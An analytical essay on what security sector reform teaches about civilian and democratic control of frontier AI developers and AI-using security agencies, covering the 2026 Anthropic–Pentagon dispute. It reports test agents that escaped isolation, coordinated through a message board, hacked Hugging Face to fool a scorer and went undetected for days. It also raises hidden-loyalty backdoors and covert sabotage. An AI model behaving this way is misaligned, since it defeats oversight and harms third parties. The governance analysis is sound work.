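# Lessons from security sector reform for placing powerful AI under civilian control

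## What security sector reform is and where it came from

Security sector reform (SSR) means changing or rebuilding a country's armed forces, police, intelligence services, courts and prisons so that they are both effective and accountable under law. Governments mostly attempt it after a war or a dictatorship, often with foreign money and advisers. The name dates from the late 1990s, but most of the practices are older. Parliaments voted on army budgets and ministries dismissed brutal policemen long before then.

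The general problem behind SSR is how people without weapons or specialist knowledge can keep control of an organisation that has both. Powerful AI raises the same problem, because a company that trains the most capable models, or an intelligence service that runs them, could gain power that the public can neither match nor easily inspect. Whether SSR's methods would work on either depends on what they were for and why they succeeded or failed.

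### After a war

In a settled democracy, people take it for granted that the army belongs to the state. After a civil war, it may in practice belong to one party, ethnic group or general, while the rebels have their own guns and commanders. Clare Short, then Secretary of State for International Development, told the British parliament that there was a special need for reform where the security sector had itself created the conflict (Hansard, 1998).

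*Security sector reform*, a speech Short gave at King's College London in March 1999, described two failures in Sierra Leone. Ahmad Tejan Kabbah won the presidency in March 1996 and signed a peace deal with the rebel leader Foday Sankoh, which included a proposal to restructure the security forces and demobilise the fighters. Neither the government nor its foreign backers did much to carry this out, and in May 1997 soldiers overthrew Kabbah. Kabbah returned to power in March 1998, but demobilisation started slowly, and in December the rebels attacked again with units of the old army on their side. Short concluded that faster work on the forces would have avoided much of the bloodshed. That can't be tested, and Short had an interest in the conclusion because the speech launched a new policy, but parts of the unreformed army did turn on the same elected government twice in under two years.

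The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy democracies, later wrote the field's standard manual. In it, the OECD (2007) points out that reformers often begin without knowing how many soldiers, policemen and militiamen there are, as happened across the Balkans after Yugoslavia broke up. So an early job, which few people object to, is to register them all and set up a working payroll.

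Disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR) comes next, which means collecting weapons, disbanding armed groups and returning fighters to civilian life. Some fighters join the new army or police, but the forces usually shrink considerably, so most have to find other work. The OECD therefore advises governments to decide the size of the new forces before they demobilise anyone. Reformers retrain and re-equip the army and police, and lawmakers write new laws on who commands them and what they may do. Oversight bodies follow, such as a parliamentary defence committee or a public complaints commission. Court reform usually comes last. The OECD treats it as longer-term work but insists that it matters just as much.

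Building a force before the institutions that oversee it causes trouble. In Kosovo and Timor-Leste, international missions created new police services but did not set up the political institutions to manage and oversee them until some years into their mandates. The OECD cites a judgement that this delay hampered both missions. It also found that, more generally, peace operations were good at basic training and equipment but worse at building management structures. AI development appears to be following a similar order, with capable systems arriving before the institutions to oversee them.

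Some of the delay is political. Former enemies often share power in a transitional government, and they tend to prefer things as they are because changing the make-up of the army may upset the balance on which the peace rests. Most peace agreements therefore cover only demobilisation, a merged army and perhaps some police training. El Salvador and Guatemala were exceptions. The Guatemalan settlement of 1996 comprised eleven accords, which gave the army a new role and also covered human rights and land reform. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the 1995 Dayton agreement left separate forces in place, and parliament did not vote for a single army until ten years later.

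### Where the idea came from

In December 1994, in Budapest, the states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed on rules for their own forces, an early international standard that had little to do with rebuilding after war. The OSCE's *Code of conduct on politico-military aspects of security* (1994) commits them to "democratic political control" of the military, paramilitary and internal security forces, the intelligence services and the police. Under civilian control, civilians rather than officers decide on the use of force. Democratic control also requires those civilians to answer to parliament, the courts and the public.

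The code's undertakings are fairly concrete. Legislatures approve defence spending, and the armed forces stay politically neutral. States promise not to tolerate forces that escape the control of their constitutional authorities. They also promise controls to make sure that those authorities do their own legal duty, which means that someone has to watch the overseers too. The code is politically but not legally binding. As the OSCE's *Democratic control of armed and security forces* explains, states report on their practice every year, so the pressure to comply comes from other governments.

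Aid donors came to security sector reform through concern about military spending. Brzoska (2003), in *Development Donors and the Concept of Security Sector Reform*, describes how development agencies kept away from soldiers during the Cold War. In the early 1990s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, whose mandates bar them from politics, began to raise military spending with poor countries as a purely fiscal matter. Germany decided in 1991 to cut aid to governments that overspent on their armies. The policy went badly because no one could agree on what overspending was (Turkey spent 5.0 per cent of its national income on the military and Malawi 0.8 per cent, but Malawi faced no immediate military threat), and because Germany was selling submarines to India while cutting its aid. Brzoska found that such pressure achieved nothing in Pakistan, in contrast to South Africa, where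 the wish to shrink the army came from within the country. By 2001 the OECD's donors had accepted that focusing only on smaller armies might do nothing for security.

Short introduced a broader idea, and a name for it, in a speech at the Royal College of Defence Studies in London on 13 May 1998. Brzoska credits that speech with first presenting the concept to a larger public. Some later accounts credit the King's College speech of 1999 instead, but Hansard's *Security sector reform* (1998) records Short using the term in parliament on 3 June 1998 for something already under way in the department. Defence reform, police reform and parliamentary oversight already had their own specialists, and the researcher Nicole Ball had written of a "security sector" ten years earlier. The new claim was that all this was development work. Twenty of the 34 poorest countries were at war or had recently been,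 Short said in 1999, and poor people themselves put safety high on their list of needs.

The term spread faster than the practice. Brzoska, writing five years after the first speech, noted that there were few actual instances of SSR. In 2009 Short complained, in *Future of security sector reform*, that it had become a "fashionable tick box endeavour" and that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had given donors ulterior motives for it.

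Meanwhile the OECD was turning the idea into official guidance. Development ministers endorsed a policy paper in April 2004, and the OECD's *Security System Reform and Governance* (2005) printed it alongside surveys of 110 countries. The paper concedes that some regions, Africa above all, had had too little say in an agenda that donors wrote. The handbook followed in 2007 and gave donors four objectives:

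1. effective governance, oversight and accountability of the security system;
2. better delivery of security and justice to the population;
3. local leadership and ownership of the reform;
4. services that the country can sustain after the donors leave.

Training police to shoot accurately, without oversight of whom they shoot, serves at most the second objective. The fourth, sustainability, is there because donors had built forces that the national budget could not pay for. The ministers' statement at the front of the handbook lists only the first three objectives, though it mentions sustainability elsewhere.

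On 28 April 2014, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2151* (2014), which the UN (2014) noted was its first resolution devoted to SSR. In it the Council resolved to keep SSR in the mandates of peacekeeping missions, stressed national ownership, and linked reform to DDR and to justice for wartime abuses. It also asked for vetting, which means checking each person's past conduct before deciding whether they may serve, to keep out people who had committed sexual violence or abused children. Most of the resolution's verbs are mild, such as "encourages" and "underlines", and it leaves each country to set its own approach. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, had just returned from the Central African Republic, where the security institutions had collapsed. UN News' *Security Council highlights critical role of professional police, military in peace efforts* (2014) reported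 that he told the Council the purpose of SSR was simply "to make people's lives safer". The Council passed a second resolution on SSR in 2020, and the UN also lists a presidential statement from 2023.

### What belongs to the security sector

In the 1999 speech, Short defined the security sector as the military, paramilitary and intelligence services and the civilian bodies that control them, and left the police and criminal justice to be dealt with separately. The term now usually covers the armed forces, police, intelligence services, courts and prisons, together with the bodies that manage and oversee them. The OECD, which prefers "security system", also includes guerrilla armies, party militias and private security companies.

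This definition includes the bodies that oversee the security forces, so a defence committee that never meets, or an audit office that isn't allowed to inspect the army's accounts, also needs reform. The OECD's list also extends beyond the state to private companies that supply guards. It is harder to say whether it includes a company that supplies intelligence in the form of software.

### Authority, ability, attitude

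Much of the field's practical advice comes from DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, a foundation that has advised governments and parliaments since 2000. According to DCAF (2015), a parliament needs authority (legal powers), ability (the staff, information and knowledge to use those powers) and attitude (the will to use them) to oversee the security sector.

Suppose that an intelligence service asks parliament for money to buy a surveillance system. The responsible committee lacks authority if the law lets the service keep the details secret from it. It lacks ability if it is entitled to the details but has only two clerks, neither of whom can read a technical specification. If it has both the legal right and the experts, it can still fail in attitude, as when a chair who hopes to be the next interior minister approves the request without scrutiny. Training cannot fix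 a failure of attitude. DCAF acknowledges that overseeing security forces provokes resistance and gives members of parliament opportunities for corruption.

Reimers, Mighri and colleagues used the same test to compare parliaments in Colombia, The Gambia, North Macedonia and Tunisia. They treat all three qualities as necessary, and their recommendations concern legislation, technical expertise and a "culture of oversight". The African Union's *Oversight and Accountability in the Security Sector*, a guide for members of parliament, adds accountability as a fourth pillar. The first three are enough for most purposes, and they apply beyond parliaments and armies, since an inspector, a court or a regulator can fail in the same ways.

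### The two AI targets

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind are current examples. Such a company decides how its models behave, who may use them and for what, and its managers answer first to owners and boards. Its nearest equivalent to the faction's army would be a model with a hidden loyalty, which is a built-in disposition to serve a particular person or group without the knowledge of others who rely on the model. Unlike a soldier with a secret allegiance, such a model could be at work in many offices at once.

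An AI-enabled security agency is a military, police or intelligence body that uses AI for surveillance, analysis, targeting or operations. One example is the US Department of Defense, whose Maven programme, begun in 2017, uses AI to pick out objects of interest in drone and satellite imagery. The two targets also do business with each other. In 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. SSR is familiar with agencies of this kind, which have a minister, a budget and usually a parliamentary committee, but not with their AI tools.

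Almost nobody has applied SSR to AI developers directly. People in the field who write about AI mostly write about security forces that use it. DCAF's *The double-edged sword of artificial intelligence in security sector governance* (2025) presents a working group on new technologies, and its concern is AI in the hands of the security sector. The fullest treatment from the centre, DCAF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector*, also from 2025, is a short introduction for practitioners, with recommendations for each group involved:

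- The armed forces should audit and review their AI systems, and disclose what they can about data, algorithms and decisions without giving away secrets.
- Ministers and defence ministries should set up dedicated bodies to manage the risks, publish assessments of how the systems perform, and report regularly to parliament and independent auditors.
- Police and intelligence services should create independent review panels for legal and ethical questions.
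- Oversight committees should protect whistleblowers and give citizens a platform for reporting abuses.
- Commercial suppliers should test and update their models to meet current rules, be open about how their algorithms reach decisions, and make clear who inside the company is responsible.
- Civil society groups should monitor and audit military uses of AI independently.

Most of these measures are established SSR tools applied to a new kind of equipment. They are sensible, but DCAF names no country that has tried them and offers no evidence on how well they work. The advice to companies is the weakest part, because companies would carry out the duties themselves or in voluntary partnership with others, and no outsider would have the right to enter, see records or impose a penalty. DCAF's own account of the risks suggests that this is too little. Opaque systems make it hard to trace who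 or what made a decision, especially in targeting, and an attacker who corrupts the training data can alter a model's behaviour. DCAF also expects overseers to use AI themselves to spot fraud in procurement and automate audits, which would help where they lack ability.

A mechanism from security sector reform that worked on an army will work on an AI developer, or on an agency that uses AI, only if the conditions that made it work are present there too. For example, the OSCE code's rule that legislatures approve defence spending has force because most armies have no other large income. The rule is weaker where armies do have other income, as in the countries Short described in 1999 whose officers owned businesses. A frontier developer gets its money from investors and customers, so a parliament that votes down a budget takes little from it beyond its government contracts. An intelligence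 service that buys the developer's model is publicly funded, so the vote still constrains it, provided that someone on the committee understands what the service is buying.

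## Civilian control and democratic control are different things

An army strong enough to protect a society is also strong enough to rule it. The political scientist Peter Feaver built *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996) on this puzzle. People create an army because they fear an enemy, and then they have to fear the army too. Shrinking it lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of defeat. According to Feaver, civilians want an army that can do anything they ask but does only what they authorise.

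That is a good description of civilian control. It leaves open which civilians give the orders, and whether anyone controls them.

### Huntington's two kinds of control

Samuel Huntington, another American political scientist, gave the classic answer to the puzzle in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called subjective control, rulers make the army resemble themselves. For example, a ruling class fills the officer corps with its sons, or a ruling party posts political commissars in every regiment. Under objective control, civilians leave officers wide freedom in military matters such as training and tactics, and in return the officers stay out of politics and serve whoever lawfully governs. Huntington preferred objective control, because a professional army has no stake in who wins elections.

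Subjective control always raises the question of which civilians are in charge. Huntington observed that when English parliamentarians of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries demanded civilian control, they wanted to take the army away from the king, who was as much a civilian as they were.

Objective control also has a weakness because it relies on officers' professional ethic to keep them obedient. Huntington doubted that the United States could keep both a large army and a liberal public hostile to military values. Feaver later pointed out that the country got through the Cold War without the conservative turn Huntington had thought necessary, and that its civilian leaders meddled in military affairs throughout. Something other than the professional ethic must therefore have kept officers obedient.

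### Working and shirking

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver applies an economic model of employers and employees to civilian leaders and the military. The civilian leader is the principal, who delegates a job, and the military is the agent, which knows more about the job and may want something different. Feaver calls it "working" when the agent does the job as the principal wishes, and "shirking" when the agent pursues its own preferences. Shirking in this sense has nothing to do with laziness. A general shirks by inflating the number of troops an intervention would need, in the hope that the president will drop the idea, or by leaking the plan to a newspaper.

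Civilians can respond by monitoring and by punishing. Monitoring may be light, as when they wait for journalists or a rival service to raise the alarm, or intrusive, with auditors, inspectors and detailed rules of engagement. Punishments run from a cut budget to dismissal. In its barest form, the agent's calculation is that it shirks if

G > p × C

where G is what the agent gains by getting its own way, p is the chance that civilians find out and punish it, and C is what the punishment costs it. Suppose that G is 10 and C is 30. If the chance of punishment is one in five, the expected cost is 6 and the officer shirks. If it is one in two, the expected cost is 15 and the officer obeys.

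Discovery alone does not raise p. Feaver thought that American civilians monitored their officers closely in the 1990s, but that friction grew because Bill Clinton had little standing with the military and was poorly placed to punish them. In the terms parliaments use, monitoring depends mostly on ability, while punishment needs both authority and attitude.

Feaver also held that civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer who thinks a policy foolish should say so and then carry it out. If officers could override bad decisions, they would also decide which decisions were bad.

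### An obedient force can still be dangerous

Charles Taylor, who had led the largest rebel army in Liberia's civil war, won the presidential election of July 1997 with about three-quarters of the vote. Under the peace agreement, West African peacekeepers were to help rebuild the national army. Taylor insisted that rebuilding it was now up to the president, let the army decline, and built up an Anti-Terrorist Unit under the command of his son Chuckie. A second civil war began within three years of the election. In 2008 a jury in Miami convicted Chuckie of torture, and a judge sentenced him to 97 years in prison.

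By Feaver's test, the Anti-Terrorist Unit worked. Taylor, an elected president, gave the orders, watched the unit through a close relative, and could punish anyone who disobeyed. The failure was in Taylor's own relationship with the Liberian public. He was its agent, but it had no parliament or court strong enough to monitor or punish him. SSR tries to repair both relationships, which is why the OSCE's code calls for democratic control and for checks on the authorities themselves.

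Powerful AI could make failures higher in the chain of command more dangerous. If software does the work of many analysts and officers, a president needs the cooperation of fewer people, so fewer people can refuse. An AI system that perfectly obeyed its lawful chain of command would fit a general's idea of civilian control, but Taylor would have been satisfied with it too.

### What Anthropic refused

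In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fought over who may set limits on military AI, and both sides appealed to democracy. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms of use allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means leaving the decision to kill to a machine.

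In autumn 2025 the Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably. On surveillance, the company mainly argued that the law had not been written with AI in mind.

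Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

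Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Department's classified networks, as Jordan Ryan recounted in *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute.

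### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

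On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Lin read the 2010 law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The Department had justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Department has installed it and that the Department tests each new version first. The government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might be poisoned, in effect with a hidden loyalty to Anthropic, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, and Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment.

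Lin also found that the Department had skipped safeguards Congress had written into the law. The law required Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which milder measures the Department had considered and why they were not enough. The committees received six identical letters that did not discuss this. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment, although the Department's regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

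Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, holding that the company had not shown that the president lacked the power to order every agency to drop its products. Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Department remained free to choose its suppliers.

The appeals court in Washington heard the case under the 2018 law. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, its judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in a database of civil rights cases. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Department. Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Neomi Rao joined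 it. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what counts as a supply chain risk under the Act.

The majority relied on past events. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in a current overseas operation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that an over-restricted model could shut down and make an operation fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

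Lin had looked at similar incidents and considered them much less serious. In the best documented one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei then told the Department that the company had no objection.

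The rulings are partly compatible because the two laws differ, but the judges also disagreed about what had happened. Lin found that the government had retaliated for speech, while the majority found that it had responded to a refused contract term. Lin also found that Anthropic had no chance to answer before the government acted, while the majority thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair hearing.

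The designation under the 2018 Act therefore keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in November. Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

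### The Department's argument

Hegseth and Trump put their case in abusive language, which makes it easy to dismiss. The argument underneath is a serious one:

1. In a democracy, the elected government decides how the country uses force.
2. The Department of Defense acts for the elected government.
3. A supplier that limits what the Department may do with its product overrides the government's decision.
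4. So a supplier to the military must accept every lawful use, and the Department may exclude one that won't.

Almost nobody disputes that elected governments should decide on the use of force, and Amodei accepted this in the statement of 26 February. Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong" supports the Department. Even if Amodei was correct that Claude is too unreliable to control weapons, that doesn't mean a software company should have the final say on whether an army takes that risk.

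However, the principle covers only one of the two disputed uses. Mass surveillance of Americans uses state power on the voters, and it could help a government weaken the people who are supposed to hold it to account. The Department can answer that it asked only for lawful uses, so Americans keep whatever protection the law gives them. That is a good answer if the law is adequate, which Anthropic disputes.

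Civilian control is intact, because Trump won an election and can dismiss Hegseth. But Americans also elect Congress, and the constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces, which weakens the claim that the Department acts for the elected government. *Authority to Regulate Military Operations* (2026), a note in a Harvard law journal, argues from founding-era evidence that Congress shares authority over the general methods by which the military operates. In *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause* (2023), the law professor Saikrishna Prakash is similarly sceptical of the many exclusive military powers that modern presidents claim.

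In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a ship on the president's orders during hostilities with France, because Congress had authorised only a narrower set of seizures. *How Supreme Court Promotes Independent Presidential Power*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the case as settling that a statute prevails over a wartime proclamation.

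The Department can fairly reply that Congress had not forbidden what it was asking for. Until Congress writes its own rules on military AI, someone has to decide, and the majority in September held that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. This argument would be more persuasive if Hegseth had given the committees the explanation that the 2010 law required, because an official can't easily claim to speak for the whole elected government while withholding information from Congress.

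Anthropic's limits did not override anything in the ordinary sense. The Department had accepted them for about two years, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier. The limits were also only contractual. Lin noted that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used Claude, so it could not have stopped a forbidden operation in progress.

The Department's best evidence to the contrary is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Department phone them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander who has to call a company in San Francisco during an attack has lost some authority, even if the company always agrees. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington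 case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The force of that objection depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. With several frontier developers competing, one company's refusal delays the Department and costs it money (Hegseth allowed six months for the changeover). If only one company could supply the capability, or if all the developers refused together, the limits would be close to a veto. OpenAI's quick deal suggests that neither was the case in February 2026. Ryan reports that OpenAI also said it opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to say what principle the Department was defending.

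Even if all three premises are true, they justify only part of what the government did. They support refusing to buy Claude, and perhaps telling contractors not to put it into military systems, but not barring contractors from using it in unrelated work. The government's own lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order that. The trade group CCIA, whose members include large technology firms and which had filed a brief for Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Kevin Frazier argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges took key meanings from a dictionary, although Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

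### The company's argument

Anthropic's case also has three premises:

1. With today's AI and today's law, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare are too dangerous.
2. A company may decline to supply its product for a purpose that it thinks harmful.
3. Where the law has not caught up, a supplier's terms protect the public.
4. So Anthropic may keep its limits, and the government may not punish it for them.

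The danger claim contains two different kinds of judgement. Whether Claude can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian is a technical question, and Anthropic knows a lot about it because it trained the model. This resembles Huntington's bargain, in which professionals say what a weapon can do and politicians decide what to do with it. Amodei presented it that way in January, writing that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in operations. However, the Department also tests the models and knows things about war that Anthropic doesn't, and it could reach a different view of the same evidence.

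The objection to surveillance is more political. Claude may be very good at compiling files on Americans, which would make the danger worse. Anthropic has no special expertise to defer to here, only an opinion about civil liberties that many voters share and others don't.

The right to refuse is the strongest part of the company's case. Companies are ordinarily free to decline contracts, and even Thayer grants this right. Unlike a soldier given a lawful order, a company offered a contract has no duty to obey. Its open refusal is also not shirking in Feaver's sense, as signing and then quietly making the model perform badly would be. The objection is that private companies do not have an unlimited right to withhold what a country needs in war, which is why the Defense Production Act exists. Hegseth mentioned using the Act but did not do so. Using it would at least have required the government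 to say openly that it needed Claude and meant to compel its supply.

The remaining claim is that the company's limits protect the public, and the objection that nobody elected Anthropic is hard to answer here. Its managers can change the terms of use whenever they like, and had already loosened them for national security customers. A company that can refuse to help a government with mass surveillance can also refuse an elected government things that voters want, and a company with worse motives could use that power to favour one party. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's limits because they seem wise has to consider what happens when another company's limits seem unwise.

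The usual reply is correct that refusing power differs from seizing it. Unlike Taylor's Anti-Terrorist Unit, a developer that withholds its product commands no one, and voters who dislike the result can have their government buy elsewhere or pass a law. The reply weakens as a supplier becomes harder to replace, which also strengthens Thayer's complaint.

Another objection is practical: if Anthropic cannot see what the Department does with Claude, its limits provide very little monitoring, and p in Feaver's formula is close to zero unless a leak or a whistleblower reveals a breach. Ryan, who spent three decades working in fragile and post-conflict countries, worries that the last safeguard in such an important area rested on private contract language, which a company can bargain away under pressure. The terms that replaced Anthropic's are no easier to check, since OpenAI's deployment is classified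 and the public has no independent way to tell whether its safeguards work.

Ryan proposes that legislators create independent technical bodies, with security clearance, to verify that the agreed limits on AI are working inside classified systems. This would meet objections on both sides. The limits would have the backing of legislators, whom voters can remove, and an outside body could check whether the Department was keeping to them. Anthropic's own evidence was that it could not check this itself.

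## Whether an AI developer is a security institution

Security sector reform has many precedents for inspecting defence ministries but very few for inspecting their software suppliers. Whether its methods apply to a frontier AI developer depends partly on whether the developer counts as part of the security sector, and specialists disagree about what the sector includes.

### Narrow and wide definitions

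Under the narrow definition, the security sector consists of the state bodies that the law empowers to use force, and the ministries and committees that run them. A frontier AI developer is outside it, as is a rifle manufacturer.

The wide definition of the security sector also includes everyone else who provides or shapes security, such as the militias and private guards on the OECD's list. DCAF's *Security Sector Governance* counts women's organisations and the media among the overseers. *Security Sector Reform as a Wicked Problem* adds that people can provide security through informal institutions, and by social control as well as by violence. The wide definition suits the countries where most reform takes place, because a villager whose safety depends on a militia and a mining company's guards gains little from a reform that covers only the police. But the Business & Human Rights Resource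 Centre's *Private security companies and security sector reform programmes guidance note* warns that programmes in post-conflict states often leave private providers out.

The wide definition has no obvious limit. A phone company that stores call records and a bank that reports suspicious payments both affect security. If they all count as security institutions, the label is little help in deciding how to treat any of them. DCAF's *The Security Sector* concedes that the simple definition leaves room for different views in each country.

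It is more useful to ask why an army or an intelligence service needs special oversight. An army needs it because it has coercive means, a legal mandate to use them, public money and a place under state command. A frontier AI developer can be compared with an army on each of these four features, and the events of 2026 changed the comparison on two of them, coercive means and state command.

### Four tests

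The security sector includes intelligence services, many of whose staff never touch a weapon. Their power comes from getting into other people's communications and computers. The leading AI developers now have much of the same power, although they have no soldiers and cannot arrest anyone.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards turned down. The agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared board, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents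 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was going on. If an army unit attacked a neighbour without orders and headquarters found out a week later, the army would call it a failure of command.

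That doesn't yet make OpenAI a security institution. When a laboratory lets a virus escape, governments respond with safety rules rather than putting the laboratory under the defence ministry. The comparison works well for accidents but less well for deliberate use, because a company whose agents can do this by mistake could also choose a target for them, while viruses are much harder to aim.

The other discovery of 2026 was closer to an intelligence service's daily work. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in some of the internet's encryption when their staff tried out models that the companies had not yet released. Finding such weaknesses is a large part of the US National Security Agency's (NSA) job. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress. None of the three companies had cracked encryption, but they believed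 they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The developers clearly fail the test of having a legal mandate. The law gives the NSA the job of breaking codes and limits whom the agency may spy on. A company has no such job or limits, so it has less power than the agency in some respects and more freedom in others. It may not break into anyone's computer, but it needs nobody's permission to look for flaws in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the government what they had found, and they don't mention any legal duty to do so.

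The comparison with a security institution is weakest on public funding, because a frontier developer gets most of its money from investors and customers. An army that loses its budget stops working, whereas Anthropic has kept operating since its dispute with the Pentagon.

State command is harder to judge because much of the evidence concerns private conversations. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any later work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

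On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI replied in a joint statement that announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial and the earlier reports could both be true if the agency asked for a halt in one narrow field.

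A government does not command a company that can decline its requests. But the companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the two sides coordinated to calm people down after a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The companies worked more closely with the government than most software companies do with an intelligence agency, though much less closely than a general does with a minister.

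### Private military companies

Private military and security companies are the nearest precedent, because they are also businesses with capabilities that states usually reserve for themselves. They guard embassies, mines and convoys, train soldiers, and sometimes fight. DCAF's *Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* (2024) applies principles such as accountability, transparency and the rule of law to these companies as well as to public forces.

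Iraq showed what could happen without these. On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater protecting a State Department convoy shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. An order left over from the occupation shielded the guards from Iraqi courts. An American jury convicted four of them only in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

In 2008 seventeen states agreed on the *Montreux Document on Pertinent International Legal Obligations and Good Practices for States*, which came out of work led by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It addresses how states deal with private military and security companies that operate during armed conflict. It sets out the existing legal duties of the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. For instance, a state may not hire a company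 to exercise the responsible officer's power over a prisoner-of-war camp, because humanitarian law assigns that job to the state's own agents. The document then lists more than 70 good practices, on matters such as licensing, training and checking a company's past conduct before hiring it. It creates no new law, and a state that ignores the good practices faces no penalty.

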